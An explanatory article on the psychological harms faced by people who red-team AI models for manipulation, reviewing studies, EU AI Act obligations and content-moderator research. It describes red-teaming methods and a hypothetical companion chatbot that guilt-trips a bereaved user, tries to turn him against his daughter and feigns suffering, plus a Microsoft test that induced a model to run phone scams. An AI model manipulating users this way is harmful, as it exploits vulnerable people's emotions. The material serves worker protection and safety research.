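# Protecting people who red-team manipulative AI models: psychological welfare, confidentiality and audit

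## What the work involves and how its harms are described

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI model behave badly to expose its faults, before or after release. The name comes from the US military, which assigned some of its own forces to play the enemy in wargames. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the colour to the Cold War, when the presumed enemy was the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists later borrowed the term for staged break-ins, and AI companies took it from them and broadened its meaning. Someone testing a chatbot may look for security holes, but may also try to draw out hate speech, bad medical advice, or attempts to pressure and deceive the user.

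Testing an AI model for pressure and deceit exposes a person to both. An evaluator, meaning anyone who red-teams a model or reads and grades its outputs, may spend a working day with a model that produces flattery, sulking or lies, and has to keep a transcript. This work may harm the evaluator. The transcript may also contain things the evaluator would not want an employer to read, but outsiders need some way to check what the tests found.

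### A session from brief to repeat

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by team members Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, describes the team's method. The paper splits an operation into the system under test, the actor the tester imitates, the techniques used, the weakness they exploit and the resulting impact.

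Suppose a company wants to release a companion chatbot, which people talk to as they would to a friend. The evaluator first receives a brief that names a harm, in this case that lonely users stay on the app longer than they want to because the model makes leaving painful. This follows Bullwinkel and colleagues' advice to start from the harm a product could do in the world and work back to how it could be caused. A good brief also gives examples of acceptable and risky replies and ranks the possible harms by severity. Microsoft's team was drafting guidelines of this kind for conversations with users in distress.

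Next, the evaluator takes on the persona of a 68-year-old widower whose daughter thinks he spends too much time on the app. The evaluator is 31 and has never married, but she draws on the loss of her father last spring. In other briefs, the tester plays a villain. Gillespie and colleagues mention harassers, sex traffickers, racists and terrorists, and point out that a tester may first have to study such groups to learn how they behave.

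Over the next fifty minutes, as the widower, she tells the model about the funeral, the empty house and his daughter's complaints, and says he will delete the app by Sunday. The first replies are kind. Around the twentieth message, the model says that his daughter never listens the way it does. When the widower says goodnight, it answers that it will spend the night wondering what it did wrong. A real user might close the window at this point, but the evaluator stays because her task is to find out how far the model will go.

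Afterwards she rereads the conversation and labels it line by line: guilt, an attempt to turn a man against his family, a false claim to be suffering. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026), King explains that Google DeepMind distinguishes propensity, which is how often a model tries manipulative tactics, from efficacy, which is whether the tactics change anyone's mind. A grader might otherwise confuse the two. Repeated red-team sessions can give an estimate of propensity, but they measure efficacy poorly because the widower is fictional. To measure efficacy, the laboratory ran nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The paper behind King's article, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), covers public policy, finance and health, and introduces real-world stakes so that the researchers could observe decisions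 as well as opinions.

The write-up identifies the model, the steps that reproduce the behaviour and the likely impact. The accompanying transcript contains everything the evaluator typed, which in this case includes a fairly accurate account of her father's funeral.

Evaluators repeat each scenario because a model's replies to the same words vary, so one ugly reply does not show how likely the next one is. The team reruns the scenario with the same opening, then with a new persona, and again after the developers have changed the model. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) coined the term "interactional labor" for this cycle of simulating a bad actor, anticipating harm, documenting it and repeating. The paper contrasts this with the work of content moderators, who decide whether material posted online breaks the rules. Unlike moderators, evaluators help create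 the material they review.

Microsoft's tool PyRIT automates part of the work by generating prompts, running attacks and scoring replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that automatic scoring works well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but they use people for questions that require emotional intelligence, such as whether an output makes the reader uncomfortable. Assessing manipulation probably requires more of that kind of judgement than spotting hate speech does, because manipulation depends on how a particular listener responds to what is said.

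### Manipulation, persuasion and material that is merely disturbing

Manipulative output is model output that steers a person toward a belief or action by exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving reasons. It may use guilt, flattery, false urgency or plain deceit.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her savings into a certain fund. One model answers that the fund charges 1.8% a year while a plain index fund charges 0.2%, that over twenty years the difference would reduce her final sum by about a quarter, and that both figures are in the funds' own documents. This is honest persuasion. It may be forceful, but she can inspect each step and disagree with it.

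A second model, asked the same thing, responds with the false claim that the offer closes tonight and adds that it had thought she was braver than her sister. This is manipulation because it appeals to her fear and vanity without giving her a reason to act.

Now suppose she is writing a war novel and asks for a scene in a field hospital. The model describes a burned soldier's last hour so vividly that the scene comes back to her at night. The output is disturbing but not manipulative, because it does not push her towards any belief or action. Some output is both, for instance when a model imitates an adult winning a child's trust in order to abuse the child.

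King draws a similar distinction. Beneficial persuasion uses facts and evidence to help people make choices in their own interest, while harmful manipulation exploits emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices. King's definition is narrower because it requires the choice to be harmful. A model that shames a man into taking up running manipulates him under the broader definition, but may well not under King's. The broader definition is easier to apply when grading transcripts, because the text shows the tactic but usually not the eventual harm. Some cases are hard to classify under either definition. For example, two careful graders could label a true and frightening fact about smoking differently, because it both gives a reason and stirs fear.

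EU lawmakers wrote in *Recital 29* of the AI Act that people who are aware of manipulative techniques may still be deceived, or be unable to control or resist them. A recital explains the reasoning behind a law and is not experimental evidence, but this one is a reason not to assume that evaluators are safe merely because they know they are in a test.

### Witness, player and target

An evaluator can stand in three positions: witness to bad material, player of a bad character, or target of the model's manipulation.

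A witness reads, watches or listens. Someone who grades a colleague's transcript of the field hospital scene is only a witness, and does work similar to a content moderator's.

A red-teamer playing a malicious user has to supply the bad intentions and think like that user. Gillespie and colleagues quote one tester's suggested motto for testers: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." In one operation, a Microsoft team tested whether a model could run telephone scams. The team wrote a prompt that talked the model into accepting a scammer's goal, added information about persuasion tactics, and connected the model to speech software so that it could hold a natural conversation with a victim.

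The target is the person exposed to the model's manipulation. The evaluator who played the widower was a target. She also played a part, but it was harmless and did not require her to think like someone she despises.

One tester can occupy more than one of these positions in a day. She may write a scam prompt in the morning and answer the resulting phone call in the afternoon to judge how convincing it is. When she acts as the target, a persona probably gives her some distance, since the appeals are addressed to an invented person. That distance shrinks when she bases the persona on her own bereavement. She has reason to do this if, as Pendse and colleagues argue, effective testing is tied to the tester's own experiences and identity.

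### Who does the work

Google, Microsoft and Meta have in-house red teams, and other employees test products on a smaller scale during development. Gillespie and colleagues observe that employees usually have secure jobs but may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request. Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid workers to reveal specified information, can also keep them from raising concerns in public.

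Contractors have less security than employees. For an early project, Anthropic recruited several hundred untrained crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and told them to "make the AI behave badly" and to judge how harmful its replies were. Gillespie and colleagues see companies shifting more of this labour to outside vendors, often overseas, where it is harder to trace the workers and insist on protections for them. Pendse and colleagues add that many red-teamers are not full-time employees and so may lack benefits that cover mental health care.

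Companies also recruit outside experts. OpenAI brought in more than 50 before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, mostly with backgrounds in cybersecurity or in trust and safety, the industry's name for handling abuse on its platforms. Experts in such partnerships often gain reputation, job prospects or free use of the model instead of money. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also run tests. Volunteers take part too, with whatever protection event organisers choose to offer. Over 2,000 people, some of them children, attacked large language models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023.

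### Why companies test for manipulation

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to deal with "systemic" risks, which include harmful manipulation, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce this duty on 2 August 2026. It sent model makers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

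A company can rely on the *Code of Practice* (2025) to demonstrate compliance, although following the code does not conclusively prove it. Companies that sign the code and make models with systemic risk commit to identifying those risks and running model evaluations when they analyse each one. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

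The code defines harmful manipulation more narrowly than manipulative output in general, as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Making one widower feel guilty doesn't meet that definition, but training a companion app to make all of its millions of users feel guilty might. The code specifically identifies conversations of many turns as a setting where models may become better at harmful manipulation.

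The code also calls for evaluators from outside the company, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or an early search has failed to find anyone qualified. Evaluation teams should receive access to the model, information, enough time (at least 20 business days suits most cases), computing power, staffing and engineering support, but the code does not list psychological support.

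A separate part of the AI Act bans certain manipulative practices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban has a high threshold but applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. A company therefore cannot rely on its good intentions and has to examine what its model does.

Laboratories have made their own promises in safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do as its models grow more dangerous. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, enough that additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably be expected. Google calls the threshold exploratory and the research behind it nascent. King reports that the company has already tested Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation. Daws reports in *OpenAI aligns safety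 practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026) that OpenAI has described how its safety work lines up with the EU code.

Google's threshold refers to change "over the course of interactions", and the code similarly refers to many turns. Both therefore favour testing with long conversations. An evaluator's exposure (the amount, intensity and duration of contact with distressing or manipulative material) also builds up over these conversations.

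### The clinical terms and how well they fit

Secondary traumatic stress means having trauma symptoms, such as intrusive memories and avoidance, after contact with other people's trauma. It is a familiar problem among therapists and emergency workers. Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Pendse and colleagues take the concept from the psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues. Burnout is exhaustion, detachment and a sense of ineffectiveness caused by prolonged stress at work. The World Health Organization classes it as an occupational phenomenon, not an illness.

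Only post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a diagnosis in DSM-5, the manual of the American Psychiatric Association. The diagnosis requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Symptoms must last for more than a month and include intrusions (involuntary memories), avoidance of reminders, a more negative mood or view of the world, and a body that stays on alert. A person who was not present at the event can meet the exposure requirement through repeated or extreme exposure to its distressing details. The manual gives the example of police officers who repeatedly encounter details of child abuse. Exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures does not count unless it is part of the person's work. Gillespie and colleagues note that content moderators have relied on this exception in lawsuits against their employers.

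The exception fits evaluators less well than it fits moderators. The criterion concerns details of traumatic events, and on a strict reading, a model's account of an atrocity that never happened does not qualify. An evaluator could therefore have every listed symptom and still receive a different diagnosis, such as adjustment disorder.

With that reservation, secondary traumatic stress and PTSD suit the witness best, especially where the material shows real victims or closely imitates them. Moral injury can also apply to a witness, since its definition includes witnessing.

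Moral injury, meaning lasting guilt or shame, is the most obvious description of the harm to the player, and researchers have reported it among red-teamers. An experiment that Pendse and colleagues describe partly answers the objection that the player hurts nobody and acts to protect people. Mel Slater and colleagues restaged Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study in virtual reality, asking participants to give a virtual learner increasingly strong electric shocks whenever she got a memory task wrong. The participants knew she was not real but still showed physical and behavioural signs of stress. The reaction was weaker, though still present, when the learner communicated only by text, as most chatbots do. However, the experiment measured stress in the moment, not lasting guilt or shame.

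Burnout can occur in any of the positions, as in most jobs, so a manager cannot tell from a high burnout score whether the material, the role or the workload caused it.

The four terms fit the target's experience least well. Her distress comes from what the model did to her, so it is not secondary trauma. Guilt-tripping involves no threat of death or injury, which rules out PTSD. She has broken no moral rule, though she may feel ashamed if the model persuaded her. She might plausibly report doubt about her own judgement, an attachment she finds embarrassing, or a belief she did not hold before the test, and none of the terms describes these. A staff survey built from trauma and burnout questionnaires could therefore return normal results for an evaluator who has become attached to the chatbot.

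## What is known about harm to red-teamers

Few researchers have studied what red teaming does to the people who carry it out. Gillespie and colleagues complained of this in 2024, and the literature has grown only a little since. The available data come from four groups: 67 content workers who answered a survey in 2023, 20 South Koreans who each tested a chatbot for up to 45 minutes, 17 practitioners in China who gave interviews, and 15 freelancers who graded transcripts for Anthropic. Only a small minority of the 67 content workers were red-teamers. None of the researchers followed up with their participants months later, and none set out to measure how a model's attempts at manipulation affect the tester.

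### Nine red-teamers among 67 content workers

Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, studied content moderation, data labelling (sorting and tagging material, often to train a model) and red teaming together. Between June and August 2023 they surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22, recruiting mostly through their own contacts, technology companies and those companies' vendors. Nine survey respondents did some red teaming, and five of them also did other content work. Seven interviewees did red teaming, but only one did so exclusively.

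The nine red-teamers had a median exposure of 15 hours a week and 1.5 hours at a stretch. Across the whole survey, 61% of people reviewed or generated content for 30 to 40 hours a week, and the median unbroken stretch was 3.5 hours. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the red-teamers' hours were low because red teaming was not yet an established full-time profession. If more people now do it full time, the 2023 figures understate current exposure.

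The red-teamers' material was no milder than that of the sample as a whole. Eight of the nine (89%) worked with hate speech, eight with self-harm and eight with misinformation, compared with 78%, 78% and 52% of the sample. Each person in a group of nine accounts for 11 percentage points, so only the misinformation gap is large enough to take seriously.

The survey had two questions about symptoms. Sleep quality averaged 3.46 on a five-point scale, between "fair" and "good". Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts averaged 2.56 on a seven-point scale, which Zhang and colleagues describe as rare. People with more weekly exposure slept worse (correlation 0.36), as did people who worked longer without a break (0.43). Exposure accounted for about 13% of the variation in sleep quality and time without a break for about 18% (the squares of the correlations), so most of the variation was related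 to other factors. A single survey also cannot show that the content caused the bad sleep, because long shifts can disrupt sleep whatever the content.

These figures cover all 67 respondents, 58 of whom did no red teaming. Pendse and colleagues later blurred this distinction by citing the study, together with a newspaper article, for the statement that red-teamers report impaired sleep, nightmares, hypervigilance (being constantly on guard) and symptoms of PTSD. Some red-teamers may well have these problems, but the survey does not show how common they are among red-teamers. One of its clearest examples of hypervigilance is a respondent who could no longer watch programmes involving gore or crimes against children, but Zhang and colleagues do not give that person's job.

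One finding is specific to red teaming. Zhang and colleagues report that the better someone was at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves for having made it produce harmful output. This finding comes from interviews and open-ended answers, not from counts or a rating scale. One interviewee described reading white supremacist blogs, absorbing how people talk there and bringing the language back to the team. Another liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it allowed the thought "I didn't come up with this." That remark suggests that coming up with the prompt is part of what hurts, since using someone else's list brought some relief.

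The same paper also contains some evidence on the other side. The researchers later showed 14 people a list of eleven challenges drawn from the survey and interviews, and asked which were accurate. Participants agreed strongly that harmful content causes psychological and physical symptoms. Moral injury was among the three challenges with the least agreement. Only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, and that person was a volunteer, so the vote is weak evidence about red-teamers. It does suggest that many content workers do not recognise their own experience in the term "moral injury".

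All 67 respondents said they had access to professional support such as therapy, and 48 had used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. Among the other 58 respondents, 43 (74%) had used it. Zhang and colleagues describe the red-teamers' rate as under-use, but two more red-teamers using support would have closed the gap. In interviews, participants gave a few reasons for not using it. One red-teamer did not feel affected enough to go, and another participant said that well-being sessions "are not for vendors".

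Gillespie and colleagues warn against taking low use of support as a sign of low need. They give the example of red-teaming organisers who called their event safe because nobody had used the therapists on call. Workers may avoid using support because of output targets, an insecure job or stigma. The figure of five in nine seeking help is therefore hard to interpret, because the other four may have been fine or may have needed help and not sought it.

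### Testing a model for insults about oneself

The only study to measure red-teamers before and after a session comes from South Korea. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. The derogatory Korean word for such universities is *jibangdae*, and people who attended them face prejudice in hiring, dating and marriage. The researchers expected people who had faced a stereotype to notice subtle forms of it that others miss.

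From 117 people who expressed interest, the researchers chose those who had described discomfort about the stereotype. They also gave applicants a trauma questionnaire and turned away seven who showed signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant vigilance. The participants had therefore felt the prejudice, but the screening had excluded the applicants most likely to react badly.

Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a commercial chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce demeaning statements about people like themselves. One participant asked to stop ten minutes early. The participants made 82 attempts in total and judged 52 successful. They filled in the same questionnaires just before and just after the task.

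| Measure | Change | Effect size (d) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress at that moment, 0 to 100 | Rose | 1.08 | below .001 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 | below .001 |
| Awareness of being stereotyped | Rose | 0.71 | .005 |
| Esteem for one's own group | Fell | 0.47 | .049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | | .241 |
| Positive feelings | No significant change | | .708 |

The effect size here is the average change divided by how much the change varied from person to person. By convention 0.8 or more is large, so the rise in distress was large. The evidence for the fall in esteem for the group is weaker. Its p-value is only just below the usual threshold of .05, and the result would not be significant after correcting for the six comparisons. The first three results would still be significant.

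The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants because of their reactions. Participants mentioned a pounding heart, shame, exhaustion and a sense that their future might not turn out well. Yet 14 said that 45 minutes was too short, and most were keen to take part again. They talked about their pride in a successful attack, their relief at discussing a prejudice that Koreans rarely discuss openly, and learning how easily a model will go along with a user. Several felt that they were protecting other people from the same treatment. Kim and colleagues think individual self-esteem may have held up because participants turned a painful experience into something useful, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

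For manipulation testing, the interviews are more relevant than the questionnaires. Some participants came to accept the model's demeaning claims as true, even though they had spent the session getting it to make them. One said that because a model learns from society's data, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Others found it hard to argue with confidently stated statistics. Kim and colleagues do not say how many people were affected or for how long, but the interviews are the closest thing to direct evidence for the concern in Recital 29 of the EU's AI Act that people who are aware of a manipulative technique may still fall for it. The chatbots in this study wrote insults on request, and nobody has measured what happens when testers face a model that is trying to win their agreement.

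The study also suggests that red-teamers can feel bad about themselves whether or not their attacks succeed. One participant was angry at having succeeded so well, and another felt relieved when an attack failed and the model's reply defended people like them. But a third, whose attacks all failed, was ashamed of having drawn on personal experience to try to get the model to call *jibangdae* students inferior. Participants who reported more effort tended to lose individual self-esteem (a correlation of −0.58), and those who reported more frustration tended to have a larger rise in negative feelings (0.54). Kim and colleagues report no such link with the number of successful attacks. These findings are tentative, because the study had only 20 participants and the analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that trying to produce harmful output may hurt red-teamers even when the model refuses.

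It is hard to generalise from this study, partly because it had no comparison group. If another 20 graduates had only read the same insults, the researchers could have separated the effect of eliciting them from the effect of seeing them. Participants also completed the second round of questionnaires before the breathing exercise and debriefing, when they were close to their most distressed. A warning about offensive content may also have led some to expect distress and report it. Kim and colleagues argue that repeated sessions could do far more serious damage. They may be right, but people could also get used to the material, and a single session cannot show which is more common.

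The conditions were also unusually protective. Participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay, and researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for signs of distress. A contractor on a deadline might fare worse than these volunteers.

### Anthropic's cheerful reviewers

The main contrary result comes from an older paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). In this Anthropic project, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks intended to make chatbots behave badly. Anthropic then hired freelancers from Upwork to read a sample of 1,000 of these conversations, rate how successful the attacks had been and tag their topics. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying.

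The researchers asked these reviewers to rate ten feelings about the work from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). Average ratings for negative feelings were very low: 0.31 for upset, 0.24 each for ashamed, nervous and afraid, and 0.16 for hostile. Positive feelings averaged higher but were still modest, with "attentive" the highest at 1.73 and "inspired" at 0.92. Most of the enthusiasm was in the written comments, one of which called the tasks "so fun".

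This finding is about reviewers, although Pendse and colleagues present it as a finding about how red-teamers felt. The survey went only to people who read other people's transcripts, which makes them witnesses in the sense used earlier. Anthropic did not survey its crowdworkers about the experience of attacking a model. Some reviewers may have done both jobs, since 17 of the attackers also came from Upwork, but the questions were about reviewing.

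Even as a finding about graders, this result calls for caution. The researchers received 49 responses from a pool of 15 people, who could each answer more than once. Answering was optional. The survey was sent by hand through the group's shared chat channel, where the reviewers dealt with the people who gave them work. The responses were de-identified, but a freelancer who hopes for another contract has a reason to sound happy, and one of the published comments reads "Happy to do more of these".

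Reviewers also had good working conditions. They earned at least $20 an hour, had no quota, could preview and skip conversations, and had daily contact with the research team. The low scores may mean that grading such transcripts is mostly harmless, or that these protections worked. The survey had no comparison group without the protections, so the scores fit both explanations equally well. The survey is still evidence against the idea that anyone who handles red-team material is bound to be distressed by it.

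Ganguli and colleagues also assumed, contrary to most later writing on the subject, that reviewing attacks might be riskier than carrying them out. They worried about asking people to read harmful conversations they had played no part in writing. Attackers could choose their topics and stay within their own limits, but reviewers were exposed to whatever the attackers chose.

Automating the attacks does not remove this problem. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which includes simulated red teaming, mentions that reviewing the results exposed the researchers to narratives of murder, abuse and self-harm. It states that people who review automated output face exposure similar to that of manual red-teamers. The researchers did not measure the effect on themselves, so this is testimony, but it is easy to believe because a program can produce disturbing conversations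 much faster than a person can read them.

### Does taking part hurt more than watching?

Pendse and colleagues offer the fullest argument that red-teamers face a danger of their own. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Red-teamers perform "interactional labor": they play a malicious user and help to create the harmful material.
2. Taking part in harm injures people in ways that watching it does not.
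3. Harm that a person knows to be simulated can still cause distress.
4. Red-teamers already report distress of this kind.
5. Employers have a duty to protect workers from the hazards of their jobs, so organisations that run red teams owe them stronger mental health support.

The description of the work is accurate for evaluators who play a harasser or a terrorist, but it fits less well when they play an ordinary user. In the earlier example, the tester who posed as a lonely widower behaved decently throughout, and the bad behaviour came from the model. Manipulation testing involves many such roles, so the argument covers only part of the work and leaves out cases where the evaluator is the model's target.

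Pendse and colleagues rely on research into killing to support the claim that taking part is worse than watching. Several studies of US veterans found more symptoms of PTSD among those who had killed in war, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences and for how much violence the veterans had been exposed to, in an attempt to separate the effect of killing from the effect of seeing violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have symptoms of PTSD, intrusive thoughts and higher rates of depression and anxiety.

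Red teaming is very different from killing in war or working in a slaughterhouse. A soldier who has killed someone cannot undo it, and was often in danger at the time, which a statistical adjustment may not fully capture. Slaughterhouse work is hard and dangerous, which could explain some of the depression. A red-teamer produces text to protect people, and that text usually goes no further than a report. The veterans' results do not show that the effect shrinks steadily as the act becomes less serious, and it could disappear for acts still much more serious than red teaming.

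The mechanism might carry over. Pendse and colleagues suggest that acting against one's values changes how one sees oneself, and they draw on two psychological theories. The first, moral injury, is an awkward fit for this claim because it can come from witnessing a wrong as well as from committing one. In the second, the psychologist E. Tory Higgins proposed that people become distressed when the person they seem to be doesn't match the person they feel they ought to be. That would explain why being good at the work might trouble a red-teamer.

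Some red-teamers feel that they have done something wrong. A participant in the Korean study hesitated to write prompts that conflicted with their own values, and felt a bit guilty about inventing experiences of discrimination. The feeling was mild and arose during or soon after a single session. Guilt has to last to count as moral injury, and the only evidence of lasting guilt in red-teamers is a handful of remarks in interviews.

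The evidence on simulated harm is more directly relevant to red-teaming. People showed stress in Slater's virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment, which suggests that mistreating a computer program can upset people. The experiment doesn't show whether the distress lasts.

Another difference is that Slater's participants had an apparent victim in front of them, while most red-teamers do not. For example, a tester asks for a racist joke and the model supplies it. But when the model acts hurt, as the companion chatbot did in its reply to the widower's goodnight, the tester is in much the same position as Slater's participants, who had to carry on despite what looked like suffering. The analogy is therefore probably stronger for manipulation testing than for testing involving hate speech and violence, which Pendse and colleagues mainly had in mind.

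Evidence about what red-teamers report comes from fewer sources than the citations suggest. Pendse and colleagues rely mainly on a study by Zhang and colleagues, an essay by Gillespie and colleagues, and one newspaper article. The essay cites the same study and article. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research is an author of all three papers. Such overlap is common in a new field and is not improper, but when the three papers agree, they should not be counted as three independent findings.

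Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong described their own red teaming in a Boston Globe article in January 2024, and Pendse and colleagues open their paper with a passage from it. Selinger and Leong write about a dead face, held up by the hair, that they expect to remember for far too long, and say that the work "takes a deep emotional toll". At DEF CON in 2024, four red-teamers from Meta asked the audience to "be kind to your red teams!" and pointed to the grim subjects they deal with. Such accounts establish that some people find the work hard, but not how many, since someone untroubled by it has little reason to write to a newspaper. The lasting image in the Globe article is also an example of disturbing content rather than manipulation.

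Employers' duty to protect red-teamers is the least controversial step. Studies of content moderators suggest that prolonged contact with harmful material can make people ill. If so, red-teamers need protection whether or not taking part is more harmful than watching. That comparison matters more for choosing the protection. Limits on hours make sense if the main problem is what people see. They would do less for someone troubled by what she wrote, who may need to talk about it with a colleague who has written similar things.

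Writing attacks could be worse for some people, and reviewing the resulting conversations worse for others. Surprise and lack of control may distress reviewers, while a sense of authorship may distress attackers. No published study has tested this by randomly assigning people to one task or the other and comparing them the same evening and some weeks later, though such a study would not be hard to run.

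### Strain that has nothing to do with the model's output

Some of the strain on red-teamers comes from the organisations they work in. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. The interviewees included company employees, outside contractors, engineers who red-teamed on the side, and university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience, and only two were women.

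Most of the companies provided no formal psychological support. "We have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health," one tester said. Colleagues looked after each other informally or put up with the strain. One tester felt guilty about "contributing to the mental harm" of colleagues. The comparison with soldiers misses this kind of guilt, because the people the tester feared hurting were real and worked on the same team.

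Much of the pressure on testers came from their success in finding faults. Companies often called in the red team just before release, when faults are expensive to fix. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the defending team ought to win, to avoid trouble later. In another case, managers were furious when testers exposed a basic flaw in a weather-forecasting system, and told them to stop. The red teams were often junior and outnumbered. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns.

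Zhang and colleagues say that good red-teamers can feel bad because of the harmful output itself. But a tester may also be miserable because her best work makes her unpopular with the people who decide her future. A survey with questions only about content will not detect this.

Unpleasant work was also unevenly shared. One of the two women Ren and colleagues interviewed said that testing for AI-generated pornography had passed from men to women at her company. Men who complained left or were moved by managers, and new female testers were steered towards the task. A man who had left the team before she joined told her that looking at such material could affect his life, particularly his sex life. This is one person's account of one workplace, so it shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

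Ren and colleagues conclude that generative AI exposes red-teamers to more severe psychological risks than traditional software does. Their interviews make this credible, but they did not measure symptoms or include conventional software testers for comparison. Their evidence about how companies treat red-teamers is stronger than their evidence about how ill red-teamers become.

Workload is another cause of harm, separate from the content of the transcripts. One red-teamer interviewed by Zhang and colleagues said the team's schedule was always overbooked because the company was releasing so many features. Another was nervous about a coming increase in volume and did not know how to keep up with it.

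In September 2026 the Financial Times reported on stress leave at the UK's AI Security Institute. It attributed the leave to tight schedules and alarm about AI and did not list manipulative outputs as a cause, so the report does not show that talking to advanced models makes people ill. Testers exhausted by deadlines need fewer deadlines, and shortening their test sessions could make things worse if the number of tests stays the same. Alarm about AI is harder to deal with. It may come from the test results, in which case a pleasant conversation with a very capable model could be as upsetting as a hostile one.

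## What research on content moderators adds

Researchers have surveyed more content moderators than red-teamers, and with standard clinical questionnaires. Still, *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) describes only a few recent studies that measured moderators' well-being or tried to improve it, with little agreement on what to measure. The most useful studies are two surveys by Ruth Spence and colleagues at Middlesex University, the second a replication of the first, and a University of Washington study that added clinical interviews. They show a good deal of distress among moderators. How much an employer can infer from them about red-teamers depends on how the two jobs differ, since some differences probably make red teaming safer and others make it more dangerous.

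### How many moderators are unwell

For the earlier survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, Spence and colleagues recruited moderators through professional networks and social media. Of these, 188 completed the CORE-10, ten questions about anxiety, depression, trauma and other forms of psychological distress over the past week. Scores run from 0 to 40. Later papers quote different figures from this survey because the researchers used three thresholds:

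- 34.6% scored in the moderate-to-severe range.
- 47.6% scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression.
- 53.0% scored over 11, the line between clinical and non-clinical groups.

All three figures are correct, but none is a rate of diagnosed illness. On a separate scale, 27.4% of the moderators had low general well-being and 7.7% had high well-being, compared with about 15% for each in the wider community.

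The survey was anonymous and open to anyone who came across it, and moderators whom the job had hurt had more reason to fill it in. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, reduced this problem by surveying moderators at a single international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. About 80% of the company's moderators took part, or 160 people. They were younger than the first survey's respondents, more of them were men, and most lived in Asia instead of Europe.

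The results were milder, though still worrying. Of these moderators, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, 33.8% scored 13 or more, and 28.8% had low well-being. Their average CORE-10 score was 10.7, against 4.7 in a general population sample that Spence and DeMarco cite. In another study they cite, 17.2% of students scored in the moderate-to-severe range, which is much closer to the moderators' rate. Students may be the fairer comparison, since many of these moderators were in their twenties.

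In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires for specific disorders to survey 166 moderators who worked for contractors of a large technology company, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They also studied 45 people in the United States, some of them moderators and the rest data labellers or technical support staff who did not expect to see much graphic material. About 26% of the moderators in each country group scored above the cutoff for probable PTSD, and between 42% and 49% scored above the cutoff for depression. For comparison, Gauthier and colleagues cite an estimate that 4% of people exposed to potentially traumatic events develop PTSD.

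Questionnaires tend to pick up people whom a clinician would not diagnose, so the American interviews are a useful check. Interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms 1.5 standard deviations more severe than the comparison group's, a very large difference. The moderators were also about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, though with so few people that ratio could easily have been much lower or higher. They were twice as likely to have had major depression at some point in their lives. That can include episodes before they took the job, so part of the gap between the groups may predate the work.

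### What daily exposure goes with

Moderators at the company Spence and DeMarco studied saw content they found distressing less often than the job's reputation suggests. Only 28.7% saw it daily, 21.3% saw it weekly, and half saw it monthly, less often or never. Hate speech was the most common kind, which 76.9% had seen, and 34.4% had seen child sexual abuse material.

Spence and DeMarco compared moderators exposed daily with those exposed less often, using the CORE-10 and a 17-item scale of secondary trauma that covers intrusion, sadness and distrust of other people. They adjusted for age, sex, location and time in the job. The table gives the average difference and its 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

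| Scale | Daily compared with weekly or monthly | Daily compared with less often |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological distress (0 to 40) | 4.49 points higher (0.59 to 8.38) | 4.68 points higher (1.09 to 8.27) |
| Secondary trauma (17 to 85) | 8.68 points higher (2.49 to 14.87) | 8.90 points higher (3.19 to 14.60) |

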